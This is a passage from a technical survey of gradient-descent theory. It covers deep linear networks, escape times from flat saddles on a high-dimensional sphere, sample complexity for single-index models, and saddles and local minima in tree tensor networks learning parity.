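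Gradient descent from the identity can fail even when the target's determinant is positive. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a diagonal target with entries −λ, −λ, 1, …, 1. With enough layers, a product of matrices close to the identity can represent this target, but gradient descent from the identity cannot find it.

### Balanced weights and a margin

In *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018) replaced the identity start by two weaker conditions. They use the same loss ½‖W − Φ‖², with W = Wₖ···W₁, but allow different input, output and hidden widths. The weights are balanced if

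Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ = WⱼWⱼᵀ for j = 1, …, k − 1.

In width one, this means that all the weights have the same size. Gradient flow keeps the difference between the two sides constant, as it does wᵢ² − wⱼ² above, so balanced weights stay balanced. All the layers then have the same nonzero singular values, which are the k-th roots of those of W.

The second condition is a deficiency margin c > 0, meaning that

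‖W − Φ‖ ≤ σ(Φ) − c

at the start, where σ denotes the smallest singular value. The distance from Φ to the nearest matrix without full rank is exactly σ(Φ). The margin therefore keeps W away from all such matrices for as long as the loss does not rise, and σ(W) stays at least c. In the width-one example, the condition requires the starting product to be at most −c, which excludes every start whose product has the wrong sign.

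For perfectly balanced weights and gradient flow, Arora and colleagues prove that the loss falls at a rate of at least 2σ(W)^(2−2/k) times its current value. Since σ(W) never drops below c, the loss after time t is at most exp(−2c^(2−2/k)·t) times the starting loss. The proof again uses the PL inequality, restricted to balanced weights whose product has no singular value below c, and the margin keeps the run in this region. The full theorem also gives a linear rate for approximately balanced weights and finite steps.

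The constants in the theorem are pessimistic, and training can be much faster in practice. For k = 3, ‖Φ‖ = 1 and c = ½, the permitted step size is about 6 × 10⁻⁷, and the theorem guarantees that the loss falls by a factor of 2.7 every 4.2 million steps. Arora and colleagues trained a three-layer network of width 32 on sensor data with 128 features. When the initial weights were independent Gaussians with a suitable standard deviation, the loss came within 10⁻⁵ of its minimum in a few hundred steps or fewer. With eight layers, only a narrow band of standard deviations worked, and runs outside it had not converged after a million steps.

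They then drew the whole product W at random and split it evenly among the layers, which makes the weights exactly balanced. Both networks now converged quickly for almost every standard deviation tried. For networks with a single output, Arora and colleagues prove that such a start succeeds with any chosen probability below ½, given enough inputs and a small enough standard deviation. The limit of ½ makes sense because a small random vector W points towards the target about half the time. With many inputs and outputs, the probability of meeting the margin condition by chance is exponentially small, as Du and Hu (2019) note in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*.

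### Wide layers

Du and Hu proved that gradient descent from an ordinary Gaussian start converges at a linear rate if the layers are wide enough. Let r be the rank of the input data X and κ the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XᵀX. If the target map has bounded norm, the required width is, up to constants and logarithms, k·r·κ³ times the number of outputs. The loss then comes within ε of its minimum in about κ·log(1/ε) steps. Linear regression with a single matrix takes the same number of steps up to a constant factor, so depth no longer slows convergence by more than that factor.

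Width helps because it makes the product of random matrices more predictable. A Gaussian layer of width m multiplies the squared length of a vector by an average of m independent squared Gaussians. This average is close to 1 when m is large, and the logarithm of the length falls by about 1/(2m) per layer. Over k layers, the total shrinkage depends on k/m. At depth 700, a vector typically shrinks to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of its original length if the width is 10, but to about 70% if the width is 1,000.

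The loss then slopes steeply towards the target from the first step. A matrix that is a sum of k terms, one for each layer, plays the role of K. Du and Hu show that its relevant eigenvalues are proportional to k at the start and remain so, because the weights move too little to change them much. The permitted step size is proportional to 1/k, so the two effects of depth cancel.

This is an example of "lazy" learning, in which the starting point is closer to a global minimum than to a saddle and training behaves almost linearly. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the choice of starting point can produce lazy learning in a network of finite width or prevent it in an infinitely wide one, so width alone does not determine whether it happens.

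The required width is large. With r = 10, κ = 2, ten outputs and 50 layers, the formula gives 40,000 before the constant factor. *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (Hu, Xiao and Pennington, 2020) shows that with Gaussian starts, the width must grow almost in proportion to the depth to avoid exponentially slow training. If all widths, including those of the input and output, are at most of order k^(1−γ) for some γ > 0, then with probability at least 0.9 the loss stays between 0.4‖Y‖² and 0.6‖Y‖² for a number of steps exponential in k^γ. This extends Shamir's first theorem from width one to much wider networks, for the squared loss and with a lower guaranteed probability.

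With orthogonal starting weights, the required width no longer depends on depth. Hu and colleagues start each square weight matrix as a random rotation or reflection, scaled by a constant. Apart from the scaling, such a matrix preserves the length of every vector, and so does a product of any number of them. The width must be at least the number of inputs and of order r·κ² times the number of outputs, which is 400 in the same example, ignoring the constant factor. The number of steps is again about κ·log(1/ε).

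The width can stay fixed as the depth k grows because each layer has to move only a distance proportional to 1/k. If each of the k factors changes by a relative amount of order 1/(k√m), their product changes by a relative amount of order 1/√m, which is small for large m at any depth.

A minimum width is still necessary. At width one, an orthogonal start sets each weight to 1 or −1. If the target is −1, half of these starts are already global minima. The other half have P = 1, and Shamir's analysis of equal weights implies that, when k ≥ 3, gradient descent with small steps moves from there towards the flat saddle at the origin.

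Hu and colleagues trained networks with widths from 10 to 1,000 and depths from 1 to 700 on artificial data. The minimum width at which the networks trained was proportional to depth with Gaussian initial weights, but roughly the same at all depths with orthogonal ones.

### Analysing trajectories or landscapes

Arora and colleagues use deep linear networks to argue that theorists should study the path an algorithm takes instead of the whole landscape. The general theorems about escaping saddles require all saddles to be strict, but some are not when k ≥ 3. They also require a good landscape everywhere, although a run may visit only a negligible part of the space. Landscape theorems give no reason to prefer a non-convex loss to a convex one, yet adding linear layers to a linear model sometimes speeds up training. The width-one formula shows how, since K = k when all the weights have size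 1.

Shamir's results support the first part of this argument. The loss ½(P + 1)² has no bad local minimum for any k, so we can't tell from this whether gradient descent will take trillions of steps or a few dozen from a given starting point.

Landscape theorems have the advantage of holding for any starting point. The theorem of Laurent and von Brecht applies to every algorithm that reaches a local minimum and to every convex differentiable loss. The trajectory theorems are much more specialised. Bartlett and colleagues assume exact identity matrices at the start, Arora and colleagues assume balance and a margin, and Du and Hu assume very wide layers. A small change to the initialisation can require a new proof. Shamir notes that standard initialisations do not generally satisfy the assumptions of Arora and colleagues.

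Landscape analysis can also explain part of a trajectory result. Achour and colleagues point out that Du and Hu's proof shows the product of all layers after the first stays at full rank throughout training. By their classification, every saddle with this property is strict, so gradient descent on a wide network with a Gaussian start encounters no flat saddles. But Du and Hu had to follow the iterates to prove that the rank stays full.

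The trajectory approach has been more successful at bounding time on these losses. It still relies on geometry, since the PL inequality that Arora and colleagues use describes part of the landscape. They also need both of their conditions, balance and the margin. Achour and colleagues show that for k ≥ 3, if the widths allow a higher rank, a saddle is flat whenever its weights are balanced and their product is a best fit of its rank. Balance alone would therefore make such saddles worse, but the margin keeps gradient descent away from them.

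### Rates from more general starts

Recent work has relaxed some of the conditions on the starting point. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (2025) proves an explicit convergence rate for gradient descent on shallow linear networks, where earlier work had shown only that it converges from almost every starting point. Training first leaves the region around the starting point, then converges at a linear rate. This rate is slower when the imbalance between the layers is smaller.

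The width-one loss with k = 2 resolves the apparent conflict between this and the role of balance in the theorem of Arora and colleagues. There K = w₁² + w₂², which is never less than the conserved difference |w₁² − w₂²|, so any imbalance at the start guarantees a minimum speed. Without an imbalance, the margin provides the guarantee by keeping the product away from zero. The bound F(t) ≤ exp(−2Gt)·F(0) extends the imbalance guarantee to larger k, but G is a product of k − 1 differences and can be exponentially small.

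In diagonal linear networks, whose weight matrices are all diagonal, the speed of convergence depends similarly on the size of the starting weights. Earlier work had explained that small starts are slow at first because they lie near a saddle. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) finds that, without regularisation, convergence remains slower long after the run has left the saddle. Small starts also tend to lead to solutions that predict better on new data, so the paper concludes that finding better solutions takes longer.

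*Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) examines the possible benefits of depth for networks with one output. Under gradient flow, the product of the layers moves along the ordinary linear-regression gradient multiplied by a matrix. This matrix reduces to K when the width is one. The flow exists for all time from any starting point, but how quickly it reduces the loss depends on how the matrix changes along the way.

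Convergence from random starts remains difficult to prove for deep networks that are not very wide. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization under Random Initialization*, prove that gradient descent from a random start reaches a global minimum in polynomial time with four weight matrices. They impose conditions on the target and add a term to the loss that penalises imbalance between the layers. They write that no such guarantee exists yet for general deep matrix factorisation.

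## Searching for one direction on a high-dimensional sphere

In deep linear networks, the delay at a flat saddle depends on the depth, the width and the balance of the layers. A simpler loss isolates the effect of the saddle, and its gradient flow has an explicit solution. Let v be an unknown unit vector in d dimensions. The parameters form another unit vector x, so training moves a point on a sphere, and the loss is

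f(x) = 1 − (x·v)ᵏ,

where k is a whole number of at least 2. The number m = x·v is the overlap. It is 1 when x = v, 0 when x is perpendicular to v, and −1 when x = −v. The minimum of the loss is 0, at x = v and, for even k, also at x = −v.

### Every local minimum is global

On a sphere, only the part of the gradient tangent to the surface matters. Here it is

∇f(x) = −k mᵏ⁻¹(v − mx),

which is zero at v, at −v and on the equator, the set of all points with m = 0. From any point on the equator, turning x towards v by a small angle θ raises m to sin θ and lowers the loss from 1 to 1 − sinᵏθ, so the equator contains no local minimum. The point v is a global minimum. So is −v for even k, while for odd k it is the global maximum, with loss 2. The loss therefore has no bad local minimum for any k.

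The value of k does affect the kind of saddle. For k = 2, the loss near the equator is about 1 − θ², so the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue and every point on the equator is a strict saddle. For k ≥ 3, all second derivatives there are zero and the saddles are flat. (For even k the loss is in fact highest on the equator, but the definitions used here count such points as saddles too.)

### How long a run stays near the equator

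Under gradient flow, x moves with velocity k mᵏ⁻¹(v − mx). Taking the dot product with v gives

dm/dt = k mᵏ⁻¹(1 − m²).

This equation has one unknown, and the dimension enters only through the starting value. If the start is uniform on the sphere, the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so m² averages 1/d and m is typically about 1/√d in size. Much better starts almost never occur; for d = 1,000,000, the probability that m exceeds 0.1 is below exp(−5000).

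While m is small, the factor 1 − m² is close to 1. For k = 2 the equation becomes dm/dt = 2m, so m grows like exp(2t) and takes a time of about ½ log √d = (log d)/4 to grow from 1/√d to a constant size. For k ≥ 3, the equation implies that 1/mᵏ⁻² falls at the constant rate k(k − 2). It starts at d^((k−2)/2), so m leaves the equator after a time of about

d^((k−2)/2) / (k(k − 2)).

The table gives these times for a start with m = 1/√d.

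| k | Saddles on the equator | Time to leave | d = 10,000 | d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | strict | (log d)/4 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 3 | flat | √d/3 | 33 | 333 |
| 4 | flat | d/8 | 1,250 | 125,000 |
| 6 | flat | d²/24 | 4.2 million | 42 billion |

The median size of m at the start is 0.67/√d rather than 1/√d, which makes the time about 2.2 times longer for k = 4 and 4.8 times longer for k = 6. Once the run has left the equator, k has little effect on the time. Going from m = 0.5 to m = 0.99 takes between 1.0 and 1.3 units of time for all four values of k.

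The largest curvature of this loss is k, so gradient descent with step size 1/k takes roughly k times as many steps as gradient flow takes units of time. For k = 6 and d = 1,000,000, that is about 250 billion steps. At the start of that run, the loss differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small for double precision to resolve. For k = 2, the logarithmic delay is the log n in the phase-retrieval theorem of Chen, Chi and colleagues.

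For any fixed k, the time is polynomial in d, so this slowdown is milder than the one in the Chebyshev–Rosenbrock valley or the chain of saddles. But the degree of the polynomial, (k − 2)/2, grows without limit as k increases. The example doesn't need a contrived starting point or a loss pieced together from separate regions.

### Why flat saddles take so much longer

The same calculation applies near other saddles. Let s be the distance travelled in the escape direction, starting from a small value s₀. At a strict saddle with curvature −λ in that direction, s doubles at regular intervals. The escape therefore takes a time of about log(1/s₀)/λ, as in the chain of saddles.

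At a flat saddle where the loss falls by c·sᵏ with k ≥ 3, the flow obeys ds/dt = ck·sᵏ⁻¹. The growth rate relative to s is ck·sᵏ⁻², which vanishes as s goes to zero, and the escape takes about

1 / (ck(k − 2)·s₀ᵏ⁻²).

The first few doublings take most of this time. The first takes half the total for k = 3, three quarters for k = 4 and fifteen sixteenths for k = 6. Starting ten times closer to the saddle adds a constant 2.3/λ to the delay at a strict saddle, but multiplies the delay by 10,000 at a flat saddle with k = 6.

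Furman and colleagues use this difference to argue that strict saddles are not a plausible cause of worst-case hardness if their negative curvature has a fixed lower bound, but that flat saddles could be. Rawal and DeWeese found escape times of the same form for deep nonlinear networks, with k replaced by r, the number of layers that start small. When r = 1, the escape time does not depend on the starting scale, just as the loss 1 − m has a slope at the equator and no delay that grows with d.

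Flatness alone does not make a saddle slow to escape. Furman and colleagues point out that, when there is noise, the escape path may also have to be hard to find by chance. On the sphere, this depends on the dimension. In three dimensions, a random start has an overlap |m| of about 0.58, and there is hardly any delay even for k = 6. In a million dimensions, only one direction leads away from the equator. Random kicks speed up escape from a chain of strict saddles, but they do not help here, because a kick of length r changes m by only about r/√d, and a random start already has |m| of about 1/√d.

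### Half of the starts never reach the minimum

For odd k ≥ 3, a run that starts with m < 0 never crosses the equator, however long it continues. The power mᵏ⁻¹ is positive on both sides of the equator, so m rises towards 0, but it slows down as it gets closer. For k = 3 and small |m|, the solution is |m| = 1/(3t + 1/|m₀|), where m₀ is the starting overlap.

By symmetry, half of the sphere has m < 0. Gradient flow therefore converges to the equator with probability ½, and the loss tends to 1 instead of 0, although no point on the equator is a local minimum. Gradient descent with a step size of at most 1/k fails from the same starting points, because its steps shrink |m| without changing the sign of m.

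The theorem of Lee and colleagues does not rule this out, because it covers only strict saddles. Each point on the equator attracts runs from one side and repels them from the other, like the flat saddle of x₁² + x₂³ + ¾x₂⁴ + ¼. For this loss, running gradient descent from both x and −x easily fixes the problem, since one of them has a positive overlap.

### Learning the direction from data

This loss arises when a model has to learn from data which direction matters. In a single-index model, each input a is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and its label is y = g(v·a), possibly with added noise. The link function g is known, but the direction v is not. The learner predicts g(x·a) and tries to minimise the squared error. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, show that the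 error averaged over infinitely many inputs is, up to a constant,

2 Σⱼ uⱼ²(1 − mʲ).

The coefficient uⱼ measures how strongly g(z) correlates with the j-th Hermite polynomial when z is a standard Gaussian. The first three Hermite polynomials after the constant are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, and different Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated. If g is the k-th Hermite polynomial, scaled to have variance 1, only one term remains and the loss is 2(1 − mᵏ).

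For other link functions, the lowest power of m dominates near the equator. Ben Arous and colleagues therefore define the information exponent, which for this model is the smallest j ≥ 1 with uⱼ ≠ 0. It is 1 for the identity, the sigmoid and ReLU, and 2 for z² and |z|, the link functions of phase retrieval. Small changes to g can change the exponent. The function z³ has exponent 1 because it correlates with z, but subtracting 3z removes this correlation and raises the exponent to 3.

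Ben Arous and colleagues analyse online stochastic gradient descent, which uses a new example at each step and then rescales x to length 1. They draw the starting point uniformly from the half of the sphere where m > 0. This restriction loses no generality when the exponent k is even and the loss is symmetric, but when k is odd it excludes the half where runs can get stuck. They expect similar results for all starting points if the noise is spread out enough to move a run off the equator.

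Up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples that x needs to converge to v is of order

- d for information exponent k = 1;
- d log d for k = 2;
- dᵏ⁻¹ for k ≥ 3.

With substantially fewer examples, the overlap stays close to zero. For k ≥ 3, Ben Arous and colleagues prove this lower bound assuming that the step size is small enough relative to the number of examples. With a looser limit on the step size, they prove only that about d^(k/2) examples are necessary.

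These counts grow much faster than the escape time of the flow because the gradient from a single example is mostly noise. If the step size is δ/d, the average gradient raises m by about (δ/d)mᵏ⁻¹ per step, while the noise moves it up or down at random by about δ/d. Over T steps the noise adds up to about δ√T/d. This stays below the starting overlap of 1/√d only if δ is at most √(d/T). The run then covers a flow time of Tδ/d, which is at most √(T/d). For k ≥ 3 this must reach the escape time, d^((k−2)/2), so T must be about dᵏ⁻¹, which is d times the square of the escape time.

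Once m reaches a constant size, on the order of d more examples are enough for any k. For k ≥ 2, the run therefore uses almost all its data to leave the equator. In simulations with d = 3,000 and the link z³ − 3z, Ben Arous and colleagues used 90 million examples for random starts, but 1.5 million were enough when the run started at m = 0.5.

The analysis on the sphere leaves open whether ordinary training, in which the length of x can change, avoids this slowdown. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) prove that standard stochastic gradient descent without rescaling needs at least about dᵏ⁻¹ examples when k ≥ 2. The bound covers many predictors, including deep networks with a linear first layer, as long as rare large gradients do not dominate. They show that the weights behave much like a random walk with no preferred direction,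 and attribute the failure to a loss that is too flat, not to bad minima.

### Smoothing the loss

Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, lower the cost by changing the loss near the equator. They replace its value at x by an average over the points

(x + λz)/‖x + λz‖,

where z is a random unit vector perpendicular to x and λ sets the amount of smoothing. For k = 3 and small m, this replaces m³ in the loss by approximately

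(m³ + 3λ²m/d)/(1 + λ²)^(3/2).

Smoothing adds a term in m that gives the loss a slope at the equator, so gradient flow on the smoothed loss can cross the equator from below. For k = 4, the added term is proportional to m², which makes the flat saddles strict.

Smoothing also makes the gradient smaller, but near the equator it reduces the noise from individual examples more than the signal. Damian and colleagues measure the signal-to-noise ratio as the squared average slope towards v divided by the mean squared length of a single-example gradient. For k = 3, the best permitted smoothing, λ = d^(1/4), raises this ratio at a random start from about d⁻³ to d⁻². The number of examples needed falls from dᵏ⁻¹ to d^(k/2) for k ≥ 3, again up to logarithmic factors. For k = 4 and d = 1,000, that is a million examples instead of a billion, ignoring constants.

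Damian and colleagues tested k = 3, 4 and 5 with d from 256 to 8,192, and the number of examples grew with d at close to the predicted power. The count of d^(k/2) also matches a lower bound for correlational methods, which learn about the data only through approximate averages of the label multiplied by some function of the input. (Translating the accuracy of those averages into a number of examples is heuristic.)

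Explicit smoothing may not be necessary. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (Wei, Damian and Lee, 2026) adds random noise to gradient flow on a fixed dataset and averages the points the flow visits. This recovers v with about d^(k/2) examples, with k/2 rounded up if k is odd. The run stays near the equator throughout. For odd k, the average of its positions points towards v even though the individual positions barely do, and for even k the direction comes from the average of the matrices xxᵀ. The method saves data but needs a long run. For odd k, the theorem requires a running time of more than order d²ᵏ⁻³. Wei and colleagues conjecture that ordinary minibatch noise can produce the same effect.

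### Using the same examples twice

Non-correlational methods can do better still. Several papers from 2024 found that taking two gradient steps on the same example can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025) explain why in *From Information to Generative Exponent*. A first step with learning rate η shifts x·a by an amount proportional to ηd·y, because ‖a‖² is about d. The second gradient on that example therefore contains terms in y², y³ and higher powers of the label, which can have a lower information exponent than y.

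For example, when the link is z³ − 3z, the label has exponent 3 and its square has exponent 2. The label's cube has exponent 1, because the average of (z³ − 3z)³·z is 324, which is nonzero. The generative exponent is the lowest exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve. For polynomials it is at most 2, and it equals 2 only for even polynomials.

*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) found that reusing batches lets gradient descent learn some non-even targets with information exponent above 1 in a fixed number of steps, but this does not hold for even targets. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) showed that reusing single examples gives a similar advantage over one-pass training. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) proves that a two-layer network trained on reused examples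 can learn any polynomial link with about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the layers are trained separately and that batches are reused on a specific schedule, so it does not cover standard training over many passes.

The learning rate must also be large enough. Tsiolis and colleagues prove that if η in the first step is too small, the higher powers of y are negligible and the number of examples needed returns to dᵏ⁻¹. They find the same transition in a variant that updates the second layer before the first on each example. For z³ − 3z, this variant needs about d² examples when the second layer's learning rate is below 1/√d, but close to d when the rate is nearly constant in d. This may explain why the best known bounds for gradient flow on a fixed dataset still depend on the information exponent, even though the flow continuously reuses all the data.

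### Results from 2026

In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) combine transformed labels with averaging over perturbed weights. Their gradient-based algorithm trains a two-layer network in polynomial time with about d^(s/2) examples, or d if that is larger, where s is the generative exponent. This matches the lower bound for statistical-query algorithms, which can use approximate averages of any function of the input and label. In their experiments, learning the link z²·exp(−z²), which has s = 4, took about d² examples.

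Links with s above 2 remain hard to learn with only order d examples, but *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) describes them as extremely fine-tuned. The difficulty is computational, because about d examples contain enough information to determine v. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) reports that noisy training of very wide networks can reach this information limit, but requires exponential memory or running time.

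For even links such as z², the generative exponent is 2, so transforming the label cannot remove the factor log d from the number of examples that one-pass training needs. In *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) show that reusing the whole dataset at every step can remove this factor for some links. They first train on the sphere with a loss that decreases as the correlation between predictions and labels increases. With the plain link z², gradient flow still fails if there are far fewer than d log d examples, because a few very large labels dominate the gradient. If the link is truncated at large values, order d examples are enough for a constant overlap with v. With the squared loss, small initial weights and the same truncated link, they prove that gradient descent recovers v exactly from order d examples in order log d steps.

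## Tree tensor networks learning parity

On the sphere, the delay at a flat saddle grows as a power of the dimension, with an exponent that depends on a fixed number k. In some networks, the saddles become flatter as the number of inputs grows, so the delay near them can be exponential in that number. Furman and colleagues describe an example in which a network has to learn parity.

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are ones, and 0 otherwise. With n input bits there are 2ⁿ parity functions, one for each subset of the bits. The learner has to work out from labelled inputs which subset determines the labels. Flipping any one bit in that subset flips the label, so knowing all but one of its bits gives no information about the label.

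### From a Boolean formula to a network

A tree tensor network passes small vectors up a tree. To build one from a Boolean formula, write the bit 0 as the vector e₀ = (1, 0) and the bit 1 as e₁ = (0, 1). An AND gate becomes a map W with

W(e₁, e₁) = e₁ and W(e₀, e₀) = W(e₀, e₁) = W(e₁, e₀) = e₀,

extended to other vectors so that it is linear in each argument separately. A 2 × 2 × 2 table of numbers describes this map completely. Other gates have similar tables, and the formula (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄) becomes two AND nodes that feed an OR node. For the input 1, 1, 1, 0, the AND nodes output e₁ and e₀, and the OR node combines them into e₁, so the formula is true. The construction works for any formula that uses each variable once, and evaluating the network takes one small calculation per gate.

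The trainable parameters are the entries of the tables. Nodes can have any number of inputs, and the connections between them, called bonds, can carry vectors of any fixed length. If every node has one input, the tree is a chain and the model is a deep linear network. If every node has two inputs, the model can represent parity by making each node an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. It can represent the parity of any smaller subset of the tree's inputs by using gates that ignore some of their inputs.

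The loss is the average of ½(output − target)² over all inputs and all output entries. A target is realisable if some choice of parameters reproduces it exactly.

### Why averages reveal so little about a parity

*Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) studies learners that never see individual examples. Instead, they submit statistical queries, each made up of a tolerance τ and a yes-or-no function φ of an input and its label. The reply can be any number within τ of the probability that φ is true for a random example. An efficient learner must finish in polynomial time and keep 1/τ at most polynomial in n.

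Kearns proved that no efficient learner of this kind can learn all parities. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random and someone picks the hidden parity f at random. The exact reply to a query is the average of φ(x, f(x)) over all 2ⁿ inputs x. For every x except the all-zero input, the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so φ(x, f(x)) has variance at most ¼. The labels of two different inputs are independent, so the variances add up, and the variance of the average is at most

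2ⁿ · ¼ / 2²ⁿ = 1/2ⁿ⁺².

By Chebyshev's inequality, the exact reply is more than τ away from its mean for at most a fraction 1/(2ⁿ⁺²τ²) of the parities, so the mean is a valid reply for all the others. If every reply is the mean, the learner can rule out only this small fraction with each query. Many parities remain, and no single answer can be nearly right for more than one, because any two parities disagree on half of all inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a Fourier version of the argument, in which a query can correlate noticeably with only about 1/τ² of the 2ⁿ parities.

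Individual examples are far more useful because each one gives a linear equation modulo 2 for the unknown subset. Slightly more than n random examples are usually enough to find the subset by Gaussian elimination, but this method fails if some labels are wrong. Kearns showed that any class of functions efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also efficiently learnable from noisy labels. For noisy parity, however, *From Approximation to Emergence* cites only a subexponential-time algorithm.

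Full-batch gradient descent, which uses the average gradient over all examples, fits the query model because each entry of that gradient is the average of some function of the input and label. The variance calculation also works for bounded real-valued functions, so a gradient step with p parameters amounts to p queries, with τ as the precision of the gradient. A tree network for 64 bits has 63 nodes and 504 parameters. If the averaged quantities lie in a range of length 1 and τ = 0.001, a million steps can rule out fewer than one in 100,000 of the possible parities.

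### A class of targets and a model of the algorithm

Kearns's theorem implies that, for any network and starting point, gradient descent with limited precision must fail on some parities unless it takes more than polynomially many steps. The theorem does not identify those parities, and it cannot show that any single parity is hard, because we could start the network at the solution for that parity. For example, *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theorem gives no bound for the parity of all n bits, although standard training fails on it in practice even for moderately large n.

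Parities of a few bits are easier. For a parity of k out of n bits, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) gives a lower bound of order nᵏ on the number of queries divided by τ². This bound is polynomial in n for fixed k, but comparable to trying every subset of size k.

The limit on precision is also essential. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) proves that gradient descent can simulate any efficient algorithm that learns from examples, including Gaussian elimination, if its gradients have polynomially many bits of precision and the network and its starting weights are designed for the purpose. The precision has to be very high because Kearns's argument holds even when the errors are exponentially small, as *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes. With τ = 2^(−n/4), for instance, 2^(n/4) queries still rule out only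 about a 2^(−n/4) fraction of the parities.

### No bad local minima among minimum-norm points

Since tree tensor networks can represent every parity, gradient descent of limited precision cannot learn all their realisable targets in polynomially many steps. Bad local minima would be an obvious explanation. In September 2026, however, Furman and colleagues proved three statements that hold for every realisable target, including the hard ones:

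- every local minimum that is a minimum-norm point is a global minimum;
- from any point with positive loss, there is a continuous path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises;
- every stationary point with positive loss is rank-deficient.

The proof checker Lean has verified the first and third statements. Furman and colleagues used language models to write the formal proofs, and themselves checked that the formal statements match those in the paper. The process exposed a gap in the case where the target is zero everywhere, which they closed. They did not formalise the second statement, because its proof relies on results from algebraic geometry outside the project's scope.

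A point is minimum-norm if no other parameters with the same output have a smaller sum of squares. For a product w₁w₂ = 6, the weights 1 and 6 have a sum of squares of 37, while two weights of √6 have the smallest possible sum, 12. In a tree network, we can arrange the tensors at the two ends of a bond as matrices A and B, with one column for each entry of the vector on the bond. The point is minimum-norm exactly when AᵀA = BᵀB at every bond. For a chain, this is the balance condition that Arora and colleagues used for deep linear networks.

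Gradient flow preserves the condition in a tree, as it does in a chain, because of a symmetry. The output depends on A and B only through ABᵀ, so replacing A by AM and B by B(M⁻¹)ᵀ changes nothing, for any invertible matrix M. The loss f therefore has zero slope along all such changes. Taking M close to the identity gives

Aᵀ∇_A f = (∇_B f)ᵀB.

Under gradient flow, A changes at the rate −∇_A f and B at the rate −∇_B f. With this identity and its transpose, all terms in the time derivative of AᵀA − BᵀB cancel.

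An ordinary random start satisfies the condition with probability zero, although Furman and colleagues regard it as mild. Starting near the origin makes the imbalance small, and gradient flow then keeps it constant. Adding a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared parameters makes the imbalance shrink like exp(−2λt), but gradient flow then minimises a different loss, and the theorem does not describe the stationary points of that loss.

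### A bad local minimum away from the minimum norm

Furman and colleagues use a small example to show that the condition is necessary. A central node has three leaves, each leaf takes an input of 0, 1 or 2, and the bonds carry vectors of length 3. The target is 1 if all three inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. At the point they consider, the network gives the right output for every input except (2, 2, 2), where it outputs 0 instead of 1. All three leaves map 2 to the zero vector. The central table also contains six superfluous entries, which have no effect because they are used only with a third component that no leaf produces.

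To correct the error, all three leaves must start responding to the value 2. If their responses have size δ, the output at (2, 2, 2) is at most of order δ³. But each response also creates unwanted outputs of order δ at inputs such as (2, 0, 0) or, through the superfluous entries, (2, 0, 1). These raise the loss by order δ², which outweighs the reduction at (2, 2, 2) when δ is small. The point is therefore a bad local minimum. Since the loss is a polynomial, gradient flow that starts close enough to this point stays close to it. A Gaussian start therefore fails with positive probability, though that probability may be tiny.

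The superfluous entries raise the sum of squares from 8 to 14. Shrinking them to zero leaves the output unchanged and gives a minimum-norm point. From there, the loss can decrease if the third component of each leaf's response to the value 2 and the central entry that multiplies these three components all grow to a common value s. The output at (2, 2, 2) is then s⁴ and no other output changes, so the loss is proportional to (1 − s⁴)². The flat stretch followed by this descent is a path of the kind described in the second statement.

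The exponent is 4 because all four nodes have to change together. The proof of the first theorem generalises this. At a minimum-norm stationary point with positive loss, some bonds have a direction that neither of the nodes they join uses. (Rank deficiency means that, at some bond, the matrix A or B has lower rank than the length of the bond's vector.) If only some nodes in a connected group of N joined by such bonds start to use the unused directions, the output stays the same because a neighbour still does not use them. If all N change by an amount t, the output changes in proportion to tᴺ, and the signs of the changes can be chosen so that the loss falls.

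The theorems also depend on the other assumptions. Bad local minima can appear if the target is not realisable or if the network contains a loop. Other losses can have stationary points that the theorems rule out for the squared loss.

### The halfway point for parity

For the parity of all n bits, Furman and colleagues take n to be a power of two and use a balanced binary tree with n − 1 nodes. Each of the n/2 bottom nodes reads two bits. At what they call the halfway-learned point, every entry of every table is ½. The network then outputs (½, ½) for every input, which amounts to giving odd and even equal probability. Every output entry is wrong by ½, so the loss is 1/8.

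This is a stationary point and a saddle of order at least n/2, meaning that within a small distance r the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1). The loss can drop below 1/8 only if the output becomes correlated with the parity, which requires all n/2 bottom nodes and the root to change at once. If a bottom node still has all entries equal to ½, the output doesn't depend on that node's two bits and is uncorrelated with the parity. If the root is unchanged, the two output entries are always equal, so the output is also uncorrelated with the parity.

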